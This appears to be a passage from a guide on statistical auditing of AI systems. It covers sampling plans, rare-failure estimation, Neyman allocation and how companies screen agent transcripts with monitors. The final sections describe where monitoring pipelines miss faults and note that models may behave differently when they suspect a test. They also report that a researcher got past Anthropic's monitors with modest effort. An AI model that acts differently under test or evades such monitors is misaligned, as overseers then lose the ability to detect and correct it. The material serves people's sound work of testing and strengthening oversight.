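Reviewers can be dependent too. The pair of monitors in the first row of the earlier table caught 75% of cases, but would have caught 83% if they had missed faults independently. For broken tools, the pair did as well as independent monitors would. Running one monitor twice probably helps less than using two different ones, because Mohl and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model agreed more than different models did. Butler and Finelli had already argued in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that engineers can't simply assume that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

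### Sampling in steps

Inspecting a few items at a time and deciding after each batch whether to continue is often more efficient, but the stated confidence is wrong if the assessor stops whenever the results look good. Suppose the true fault rate is 5%. A sample of 59 items then has about a 5% chance of containing no faults. An assessor who finds a fault, dismisses it as bad luck and draws a new sample of 59 gets another 5% chance. After ten samples, the chance that at least one had no faults is 39%, and an assessor who keeps drawing samples is certain to get one eventually.

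Statisticians have developed a sound way to decide how many ballots to check after an election, called a risk-limiting audit. Officials compare the machine count with a hand count of randomly chosen ballots. They keep adding ballots until the sample gives strong evidence that the declared winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The audit is designed so that, if the declared winner is wrong, the chance of a full hand count is at least some high level fixed in advance.

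Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, contrast risk-limiting audits with audits that aim only to find at least one error. Machines and people will nearly always read a few marked ballots differently, so a large sample will almost certainly contain an error even if the right candidate won. It is more useful to ask whether a wrong outcome would probably have produced more errors than the auditors found. Hall and colleagues say the size of the first sample isn't important for controlling the risk of accepting a wrong outcome, as long as the rule for stopping is sound; a poor choice only makes the audit less efficient. They tried the method in four contests in three California counties in 2008 and concluded that the versions they used were too complex for routine use on a large scale.

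Recent versions keep a running measure of the evidence, which behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against a claim, on terms that are fair or unfavourable if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim can therefore reject the claim as soon as the measure reaches 20. For a risk of α, the threshold is 1/α. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) uses this rule to check whether a party won a majority of seats. Auditors draw ballots from many seats in rounds.

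An assessor can use the same rule to test the claim that at least 5% of items are faulty, by betting that the rate is only 1%. A sound item multiplies the winnings by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and a faulty one multiplies them by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The assessor stops when the winnings reach 20.

| Faults found | Items needed, plan fixed in advance | Items needed, checking after every item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
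| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Checking after every item requires a little over a fifth more inspections in these cases, but the assessor doesn't have to guess beforehand how many faults will turn up, and can continue after an unlucky start. A second bet, that the rate is 15%, can reveal a bad system early. Each fault then multiplies the winnings by 3 and each sound item by 0.895, so four faults in the first dozen items are enough to conclude that the rate is above 5%.

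Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply such bets to audits in which the auditor also chooses what to test next based on earlier results. They note that people who test AI this way often examine only 10 to 50 cases. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a sound conclusion after as few as 20.

If such a search finds a type of case in which the system performs below the required standard, the auditor can conclude that the system is not sound. If it finds none, the auditor can conclude only that this search failed, unless the method would eventually find any such weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such a method and a large enough budget, passing the audit does show that the system is sound for every group of cases above a chosen size. As with any targeted search, the results can't provide an average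 fault rate.

Election officials who are still in doubt after an audit can count every ballot, and the law treats the result as the truth. Most AI audits lack this option. An assessor can check all of 20 agents, but not all of 50,000 decisions a month. When a full check isn't possible, the assessor should decide in advance on a maximum sample size and on what happens if the evidence is still weak when the sample reaches it. A reasonable default is to report that the system hasn't met the standard.

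### Failures too rare for any sample

By the rule of three, an assessor needs three million runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that an agent causes one in fewer than one run in a million. The 20 agents in the invented portfolio would take 125 years to produce that many runs, and the agents will have changed many times by then. Reading the runs would take 1.5 million hours.

The same limit applies to testing self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the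 report. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before cars went on sale.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli calculated that software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for over a million years, on average, before it failed once. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement didn't help, because the last few bugs would also take impractically long to appear.

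Such rare failures matter because people use AI on a large scale. At one failure per million runs, the invented portfolio would have one about every 40 years. A model that answers a million questions a day would have one a day on average. A regulator responsible for that model therefore has to care about failure rates that a single company could reasonably ignore.

Testers can make rare failures easier to observe by sampling many answers to each question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) asked five small models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An AI judge scored the answers, so false alarms could inflate the second figure. A judge that wrongly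 flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the questions. But Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer for only 18% of the questions, which suggests that the judge's false alarm rate is much lower than one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues avoided collecting 10,000 answers by altering each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, much as an assessor weights inspections by their chance of selection. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an assessor of purchased systems usually lacks. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several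 orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one question is little help in estimating the figure for another.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and discusses methods that break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one run in 100 reaches a first warning stage, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those ends in failure, the overall rate is one in a million. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs, provided that the failure passes through those stages.

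Auditors can also extrapolate from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each question in a small set produces a harmful answer. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. From 900 questions, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

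A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for a developer to decide whether to worry, but too imprecise to certify that a system is safe. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the original test. They also assumed that future questions resemble the test questions, an assumption that fails if users find new purposes for a system or attackers learn what works. Assessors could try the method on agents, but a single agent run takes far longer than answering a question, and the method needs many repetitions of each task.

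Stress testing, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, can find a catastrophic failure that a random sample would miss. One confirmed case proves that the failure is possible and gives the owner something to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in normal use. Jones and colleagues point out that a determined search may find failures too rare ever to happen in practice, and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. To judge how much to trust a stress test that finds no failures, an assessor can plant a serious fault in a copy of the system and see whether the testers find it.

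For the worst failures, checking what a system can do is often more useful than reading more transcripts. If an assessor confirms that an agent has no way to make payments, directly or through another system, that is stronger evidence against a disastrous payment than 3,000 clean transcripts, as long as the restriction stays in place.

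## Dividing the sample between high and low stakes

Suppose the assessor's reviewers can inspect 1,000 items a month from the invented portfolio. If they divided their reviews in proportion to each group's size, they would inspect about two agent runs and about 950 items from the low-stakes tools. Few people would want that split. A better one depends partly on statistics and partly on how bad a fault in each group would be.

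### Items to inspect every time

Financial auditors may examine some items individually, which they call "key items", before sampling the rest. All seven firms in the FRC's review of sampling practice allow this. Key items add nothing to the sampling error. *Audit sampling and how to improve it*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, points out that the remaining population then carries less risk and needs a smaller sample.

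In the invented portfolio, the key items might be all agent runs that moved more than $10,000 and all decisions to end someone's housing benefit. The assessor should be able to justify whatever threshold they choose. The FRC's inspectors found that audit teams rarely recorded why they had chosen their key items. Those that did usually wrote that they had taken everything above 50% of performance materiality, the error limit auditors use when planning tests, but gave little or no reason for choosing 50%.

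The guidance on key items at two of the firms dealt almost entirely with size. Size alone is a poor guide for AI systems, since a $200 payment that an agent made after a person refused permission may matter more than a correct $20,000 payment. The FRC praised one team for picking items by risk, understanding the population well and writing down its reasoning.

### Neyman allocation

For the remaining items, the standard method is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply it to the evaluation of AI models. If stratum h has Nₕ items with a standard deviation of Sₕ, and the assessor can inspect n items in all, the stratum's share is

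nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

This split gives the smallest possible sampling error for the estimated total. When each item is either faulty (1) or sound (0), and a share p are faulty, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is zero if all the items are sound or all are faulty, and one review would then be enough to establish the state of the whole group. The table assumes fault rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

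| Group | Items (N) | Fault rate | S | N × S | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 2,000 | 5% | 0.218 | 436 | 12 |
| Decisions about people | 50,000 | 1% | 0.0995 | 4,975 | 134 |
| Low-stakes outputs | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0316 | 31,607 | 854 |

The gain over a split by size is small. At these rates the portfolio has 1,600 faulty items a month, and the typical error in estimating that number falls from about 1,290 to 1,170. Experiments with AI models have also found modest gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate Neyman split had 16% less squared error than uniform random sampling, which saves about one review in six. Splitting by size, or giving every group the same number, saved about 9%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that dividing human reviews by stratum cut the number needed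 by up to 12.9%.

### Harm weights

So far, every fault has counted the same. Suppose the assessor instead judges that one faulty agent run is as bad as 20 wrong decisions or 1,000 faulty outputs. The assessor then multiplies each group's N × S by a harm weight: 1,000 for runs, 50 for decisions and 1 for outputs. The split changes from 12 runs, 134 decisions and 854 outputs to 609 runs, 347 decisions and 44 outputs.

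The two splits differ because the assessor is estimating different quantities. With equal weights, the assessor estimates how many items are faulty, and most of the uncertainty comes from the million outputs. With harm weights, the assessor estimates total harm, and the 100 faulty agent runs account for 100,000 of the 126,000 units of harm, although they are only 6% of the faulty items.

| Split (runs, decisions, outputs) | Typical error in number of faulty items (true number 1,600) | Typical error in total harm (true total 126,000) |
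|---|---|---|
| By size: 2, 48, 950 | 1,290 | 310,000 |
| Neyman, equal weights: 12, 134, 854 | 1,170 | 127,000 |
| Neyman, harm weights: 609, 347, 44 | 4,770 | 20,000 |
| A third each: 333, 333, 334 | 1,750 | 26,000 |

An estimate of harm based on the equal-weight split would typically be off by as much as the total harm. The harm-weighted split also finds more faults, about 34 a month compared with three, because it puts more reviews where faults are common. But it provides very little information about the low-stakes tools, because a sample of 44 outputs has only a 4% chance of including a faulty one.

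Giving each group a third of the reviews does fairly well on both measures here, so it is a reasonable choice when people can't agree on the weights. An equal split can do badly when every item counts the same and some groups are far larger than others. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers to test questions by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checked answers, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks. Splitting the checks by group size reduced this to 2.5 points, and an ideal Neyman split reduced it to 2.4.

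### Stating and testing the weights

It is a judgement that a faulty agent run is 20 times as bad as a wrong decision about a person, and no sample can show it to be true. The assessor should state this judgement in terms that a reader who knows no statistics can dispute, and should check how much the split of the sample changes under other reasonable weights.

| Weights (run, decision, output) | Agent runs | Decisions | Outputs |
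|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 50, 1 | 609 | 347 | 44 |
| 100, 50, 1 | 134 | 768 | 98 |
| 1,000, 500, 1 | 147 | 842 | 11 |
| 1,000, 50, 10 | 436 | 248 | 316 |

A poor choice of weights makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. If the assessor splits the sample using a weight of 1,000 for agent runs and later decides that 100 was right, the same reviews still give a valid estimate of harm under the new weight, though its typical error is about 40% larger than with the best split. Publishing the fault rate for each group separately therefore helps readers apply their own weights.

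Wrong guesses about fault rates matter less than wrong guesses about harm weights, because the formula uses roughly the square root of the fault rate. If the agents' fault rate were 1% instead of 5%, their share would fall from 609 reviews to 415. If their harm weight were a fifth as large instead, their share would fall to 237.

Sometimes the formula gives a group more reviews than it has items. Suppose 60 of the agent runs could each have moved a very large sum, and the assessor gives them a weight of 50,000. Their share comes to 482 reviews, so the assessor should inspect all 60 and divide the other 940 reviews among the remaining items. Neyman allocation can therefore lead to the same result as picking key items, but with a stated reason for the threshold.

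A group's share of the sample can also be too small to support any conclusion. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a split designed to estimate one average can neglect groups that matter for fairness or safety, and they recommend a minimum number for each group. If all 44 outputs are sound, the assessor can conclude only that the tools' fault rate is below about 7%. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 outputs, all of them sound.

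### Reviews that take longer

The time needed for a thousand reviews depends on how they are split between the groups. At the 30, ten and one minutes per item assumed earlier, the equal-weight split takes about 43 hours and the harm-weighted split about 363. If reviewers' time is the limit, the assessor should divide each group's N × S, including any harm weight, by the square root of the review time per item.

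The same 363 hours now cover 541 runs, 534 decisions and 215 outputs, or 1,290 reviews in all. The typical error in the estimate of harm is about 5% lower than before. The assessor also gets nearly five times as many reviews of low-stakes outputs for less than three extra hours of work on that group, which may be the larger benefit.

### When nobody knows the fault rates

An assessor who has never inspected the portfolio must first estimate the fault rates. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes testing every group a few times, measuring how much the results vary, and using Neyman allocation for the rest of the budget. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, adds that the split must be based on such pilot data, not on the final results.

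A small pilot can be very misleading when faults are rare. If the fault rate is 0.1%, a pilot of twenty outputs contains no faults 98% of the time. The measured standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates no further reviews to the tools.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. When they used a small pilot to decide how to divide the sample among the groups, the squared error was 4 to 38 times that of the ideal split. Sampling the same number from every group was much safer, with a squared error 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal.

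The paper's method, TS-Neyman, chooses one item at a time. Before each choice, it randomly draws a standard deviation for each group from the values that are plausible given the results so far. A group with few results can still get a high value, so the method keeps returning to it. Its squared error was within about 15% of the ideal. An assessor who has to plan a month's reviews in advance can't use this method directly, but can avoid the worst failure by assuming that every group has at least a small fault rate.

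### Monetary unit sampling

Items within a group can also differ greatly in their stakes. One loan decision may involve $2,000 and another $2 million. Financial auditors often handle this with monetary unit sampling, in which the sampling unit is a single dollar. The auditor selects dollars and examines the transactions that contain them, so a transaction's chance of selection is proportional to its value.

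Suppose a bank's loan system approves $200 million in loans a month and the auditor wants to make 100 selections. Dividing $200 million by 100 gives an interval of $2 million. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first $2 million and then every two-millionth dollar after it. A $20,000 loan has a 1% chance of selection, a $500,000 loan has a 25% chance, and any loan of at least $2 million is certain to be selected.

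The interval thus provides a threshold for key items. The FRC ran one invented case, a population worth £31.5 million, through all seven firms' tools, which gave sample sizes of 71 to 79. With 75 selections, the interval would be £420,000. In this case, the threshold that teams used without explanation, half of performance materiality, would have been £600,000.

The auditor projects the results using the fraction of each selected item's value that is wrong. If the $20,000 loan should have been $15,000, a quarter of its value is wrong. The loan represents $2 million, so the projected error is a quarter of that, or $500,000. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer, because dividing the $5,000 error by the loan's 1% chance of selection also gives $500,000.

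For AI decisions, the assessor needs a measure of stakes that is available for every item before anyone reviews it. For loans, the amount requested works better than the amount approved, because a refused loan has an approved value of zero and a sample based on approved amounts would never include a wrongful refusal. For an agent run, the measure could be the most money the agent had permission to move, or the number of customer records it could change. For benefit decisions, it could be the monthly payment multiplied by the number of months at stake.

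The assessor could also select items in proportion to their harm weights. The month's items have 5.5 million units of potential harm, of which 2 million belong to agent runs, 2.5 million to decisions and 1 million to outputs. A thousand selections would therefore include about 364 runs, 455 decisions and 182 outputs. Agent runs get fewer reviews than under harm-weighted Neyman allocation because this method ignores their higher fault rate.

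### Sampling by value and predicted error

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends value-based sampling to use AI predictions. An auditor wants to estimate the fraction of a company's recorded money that is misstated, to within a chosen margin, by checking as few transactions as possible. An AI system has examined the paperwork and predicted what fraction of each transaction's value is wrong. Because the system learned from other data, its accuracy for this company and year is unknown.

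An auditor who insisted on complete certainty would check transactions from the largest down, stopping when the unchecked ones made up less than the margin. For a margin of 5%, that means checking more than 95% of the money. An auditor who accepts a small risk of error can select transactions at random and stop much earlier.

Shekhar and colleagues propose two ways to choose the next transaction. The first selects each transaction with probability proportional to its value, and the second with probability proportional to its value times its predicted error. With perfect predictions, the second method would give the exact answer at every draw.

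For example, suppose a $100,000 transaction is 10% wrong and a $20,000 one is 50% wrong. Each contains a $10,000 error, so each gets a 50% chance of selection. Dividing the $10,000 error by 50% gives the true total error of $20,000, whichever transaction the auditor draws.

An AI monitor usually gives only the probability that an item is faulty. The best chance of selecting each item is then proportional to its value times roughly the square root of that probability, as in Neyman allocation. Using the probability itself instead of its square root would send too many reviews to the items that look worst.

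The auditor tracks the results with a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that stay valid whenever the auditor stops. The method uses the same kind of betting as the stopping rules for elections, but the auditor bets against every possible answer at once, from 0% misstated to 100%. The answers not yet ruled out form the current range, and the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

The auditor can narrow the range further because the total error can't be smaller than the error already found, or larger than that amount plus the value of everything still unchecked. This helps most when a few transactions account for much of the money.

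In simulations, sampling by value gave narrower ranges than uniform sampling in all four cases tested, especially when there were few large transactions. Without the arithmetic limits, uniform sampling didn't reach a 5% margin until the auditor had checked every transaction. When the predictions were within 10% of the true errors, sampling by value and prediction did even better.

### What happens when predictions are poor

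Suppose the AI system predicts almost no error for a large transaction that is entirely wrong. The auditor is very unlikely to draw that transaction, and it gets an enormous weight if drawn. If the predicted error is exactly zero, the auditor can never draw it. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend sampling by prediction only when the auditor knows a limit on how wrong the predictions can be.

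Otherwise, the auditor samples by value alone and uses the predictions to adjust the estimate. After each draw, the auditor compares the selected transaction's predicted error with the average predicted error expected under the sampling method. If the sample happens to contain transactions with high predicted errors, and past predictions have matched the errors found, the auditor adjusts the estimate downwards. The adjustment averages zero, so it can't bias the result, and it shrinks towards zero if the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the errors.

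Another test used data from house sales in King County, Washington, with artificial errors in the prices. Sampling by value needed far fewer checks than uniform sampling. The predictions reduced the number further, and helped more when their correlation with the errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. These results show that the method works when errors follow a pattern a model can learn, but errors in a real company might not.

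The method also assumes that an error can't exceed the recorded value. This is reasonable for a sale, where the company can lose at most the amount it recorded, but it is often false for AI decisions. Wrongly refusing a family a $300 benefit can lead to an eviction that costs them far more, so the assessor would have to value each decision at the most harm it could plausibly do.

### Letting predictions replace some reviews

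Predictions can also fill in for the items that nobody reviews. Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of the month's 50,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 400, it flags six, but reviewers find only four wrong decisions. The monitor overstated the rate in the sample by 2 in 400, or half a percentage point, so the corrected estimate for the month is 0.7%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

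Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed having reviewers check mainly the items the model is uncertain about, and weighting the corrections to account for each item's chance of selection. This method is also weak when the model is confidently wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, tried it on a survey of US voters, using a model trained on little data, and got less precise results than with uniform sampling.

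The proposed remedy is to mix the two methods, moving closer to uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. In the experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone. The proof applies only to large samples, and the mixture can still be poor if the user badly misjudges how wrong the scores might be.

The gains can be large when the predictions are good. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use the data to set how strongly uncertainty affects an item's chance of review. They used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts are in patients above and below 40. Their estimate was as precise as one based on nearly three times as many expert labels chosen at random.

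Rare faults are a much harder case. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The expensive rater should review all of the most uncertain items, and should review other items more often when the cheap rater's expected error on them is larger. But if the cheap rater's average squared error is about as large as the variance of the true ratings, using only the expensive rater is better.

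For a fault rate of 0.1%, the variance is about 0.001. A monitor that disagrees with reviewers on 1% of outputs has a squared error of 0.01, ten times the variance, so its raw flags would make an estimate of the fault rate worse. For agent runs with a 5% fault rate, the monitor can disagree with reviewers on just under 5% of runs before its raw flags make the estimate worse. Converting flags into realistic probabilities of a fault can make them more useful, but the assessor needs confirmed faults to do that.

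Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different correction. They had eight AI models judge each other's answers to text questions and calculated how many human labels the assessor would need to correct for each judge's mistakes. Only six of the 56 pairings needed fewer labels than checking random answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, yet correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. No pairing saved labels on questions with images.

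### Mistakes that auditors make in practice

Accounting firms usually adjust for stakes by requiring more confidence where the risk is higher. The FRC found that they generally require 90% to 95% confidence for the most serious risks, 70% for medium ones and 33% to 50% for low ones. If an auditor finds no faults in a sample, it must contain 59 items to rule out a 5% fault rate with 95% confidence, 24 items with 70% confidence and eight with 33%. Even if 5% of all items were faulty, a sample of eight would contain no faults about two times in three, so it offers little assurance by itself.

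Firms reduce these samples when other work has already provided some evidence. In the FRC's generalised example, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from testing the company's controls and the other 30% from a sample. Adding the percentages this way is doubtful. If two independent tests have a 60% and a 30% chance of catching a serious problem, there is a 72% chance that at least one catches it. To reach 90%, the sample would need a 75% chance of catching the problem, which takes 28 items instead of seven at a 5% fault rate.

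The FRC found that audit teams usually didn't explain why they thought other work had provided assurance, although relying on that work often cut their samples substantially. An assessor could make the same mistake by counting a developer's own safety tests as 60% of the evidence.

Some teams also recorded their selection as random when it was haphazard, meaning that a person had picked items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Haphazard samples are more likely to be biased than random ones, which can make projections from them wrong. There is seldom a good reason to select this way from an electronic list. AI logs are electronic, so the assessor can use software to draw the items at random and can keep the random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw.

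Another common mistake was using one sample for two tests when it was large enough for only one of them. In the FRC's example, an auditor needs 15 items to check that a report is reliable and 40 to check the amounts in it. The auditor should draw 40 and run the first test on 15 of them, but some teams drew only the smaller number and used it for both. An AI assessor could easily make the same mistake with agent runs. Fifteen runs may be enough to test whether the logs are complete by comparing them with an independent record, but too few to estimate how often the agents break rules.

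Some firms initially struggled to explain how their sampling methods followed from the underlying statistical models, in some cases because the models were decades old. Harm weights could become equally hard to explain if a spreadsheet still gives agent runs a weight of 1,000 long after everyone has forgotten who chose that number and why. The assessor should record the reasons for the weights and the date they were chosen, and reconsider them whenever agents gain new permissions.

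## Choosing which logs people read after automated screening

Harm weights might lead an assessor to review 609 of the month's 2,000 agent runs, but the assessor must still choose which ones. A random sample would support estimates, but most of the runs in it would be ordinary. AI companies have far more transcripts than this and use software to make the first selection. A monitor flags some transcripts, further software discards likely false alarms and summarises the rest, and people read a few of the transcripts that remain.

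### One transcript in a million

Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the public figures on how companies monitor the AI agents their own staff use. It reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the monitoring in an appendix.

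| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million |
| Monitors flag | about 100,000 |
| People read | about 50 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the total in the first row. Pistillo and colleagues derived it from the company's statement that monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand. People therefore read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. Reading 50 transcripts at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job.

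Pistillo and colleagues infer from a post OpenAI published in March 2026 that the company's monitoring escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding runs for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the comparison is loose because escalating a run is not the same as reading it.

Some filtering is unavoidable, because most flags are false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts contain a serious fault, and a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the sound ones. It would produce 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. At half an hour per transcript, people would need about 5,400 hours to read everything flagged, and would spend 93% of that time on sound transcripts.

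Anthropic's filtering does much more than remove most of the false alarms, since people read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The steps between the monitor and the reader therefore matter at least as much as the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

### Why flags can't reveal what the pipeline misses

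If people read 50 transcripts in a week and confirm ten faults, there were at least ten faults, but there could have been 12 or 12,000. A fault goes uncounted if no monitor screened the transcript, the monitor didn't flag it, the filter discarded the flag, nobody opened the transcript, or the reader overlooked the fault.

Gaps in coverage can be large. Until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since expanded its monitoring of internal agents to "most other forms" of use, which still leaves some out.

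A monitor can also miss faults that are obvious to a person. To find out how often AI models had refused cybersecurity tasks in a set of tests, Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read some of the transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of these words. The search results alone would have suggested that refusals were rare.

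METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's monitoring as part of a wider review. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

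The METR review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it assessed the company's evidence but did not test its monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change before publication. An assessor who saw only the public report would have rated the monitoring too highly.

### Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts

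The most direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to read some of the transcripts it passed. Suppose a monitor leaves a million transcripts unflagged. The assessor draws 3,000 of them at random, people read them, and none contains a fault. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of the unflagged transcripts are faulty. The monitor may still have missed almost 1,000 faulty transcripts.

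This limit assumes that the readers never miss a fault. If they notice only 70% of faults, the limit rises to about 1,430. The reading takes 1,500 hours, and a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need more than a year to finish.

Missing 1,000 faults would be more worrying if the monitor caught few than if it caught many. If people checked all the flags and confirmed 4,000 faults, the monitor caught at least 80% of the total. If they confirmed only 20, it may have caught as few as 2%. The same clean sample is therefore fairly reassuring about a monitor that finds many faults, but gives little information about one that finds few.

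If the sample does contain faults, the assessor can estimate how many the monitor missed. Three faulty transcripts in 3,000 suggest about 1,000 in the million, with a 95% range of roughly 200 to 2,900. The faulty transcripts also show what kind of fault the monitor misses, which may be more useful than the estimate.

Many monitors give each transcript a score. People will probably find more missed faults if they mainly read transcripts that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but they will learn less about how many faults the monitor missed in total. Suppose 10,000 of the million transcripts are in that group, and the assessor takes half of the 3,000 readings from it. If all 3,000 transcripts are clean, the monitor may have missed nearly 2,000 faults instead of 1,000, because only 1,500 of the readings came from the other 990,000 transcripts.

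Dubois and colleagues suggest ways to cover more transcripts, such as reading only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. These shortcuts are good for exploring. In a random sample meant to measure missed faults, they lower readers' sensitivity by an unknown amount, so people should read the sampled transcripts in full.

Reading a random sample of logs works much better for a small portfolio than for a large AI developer. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 40 of the month's 2,000 agent runs, and reviewers confirmed that 12 were faulty. Reading a random 300 of the other 1,960 runs would take 150 hours. If reviewers found no faults in them, they could be 95% confident that the monitor missed at most 17 faulty runs, and so caught at least 12 of 29, or 41%.

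If Anthropic used ten of its 50 weekly readings for unflagged transcripts, it would read 520 of them in a year. Even if it found no faults in them, the fault rate could still be nearly 0.6%, or about 290,000 of 50 million transcripts a week.

### Planting known faults

An assessor can measure sensitivity with far less reading by planting faults and counting how many the pipeline catches. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant such faults throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. Each company would report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

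Other industries already test their staff on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch. US clinical laboratories must analyze test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the known results. Laboratories that don't take part face sanctions.

Suppose an assessor plants 100 faults across a company's agent runs and follows each one through the pipeline.

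| Stage | Planted faults remaining | Share that got through this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor plants the fault | 100 | |
| A monitor screens the transcript | 90 | 90% |
| The monitor flags it | 72 | 80% |
| The filter keeps the flag | 54 | 75% |
| A person opens the transcript | 27 | 50% |
| The person notices the fault | 19 | 70% |

The monitor catches 80% of the faults it screens, but the pipeline as a whole catches only 19%. With 100 planted faults, the 95% range for that figure is about 12% to 28%. The table shows that a perfect monitor would raise the total to only about 24%, while having people open all 54 transcripts that the filter kept would raise it to about 38%.

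So far, companies have published tests only of the early stages. Apollo Research has planted faults of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what such software flags, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Planted faults tend to make a pipeline look better than it is. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. And an assessor can plant only faults that someone has thought of. People who look for weaknesses can find others. METR (2026) reports that a researcher inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

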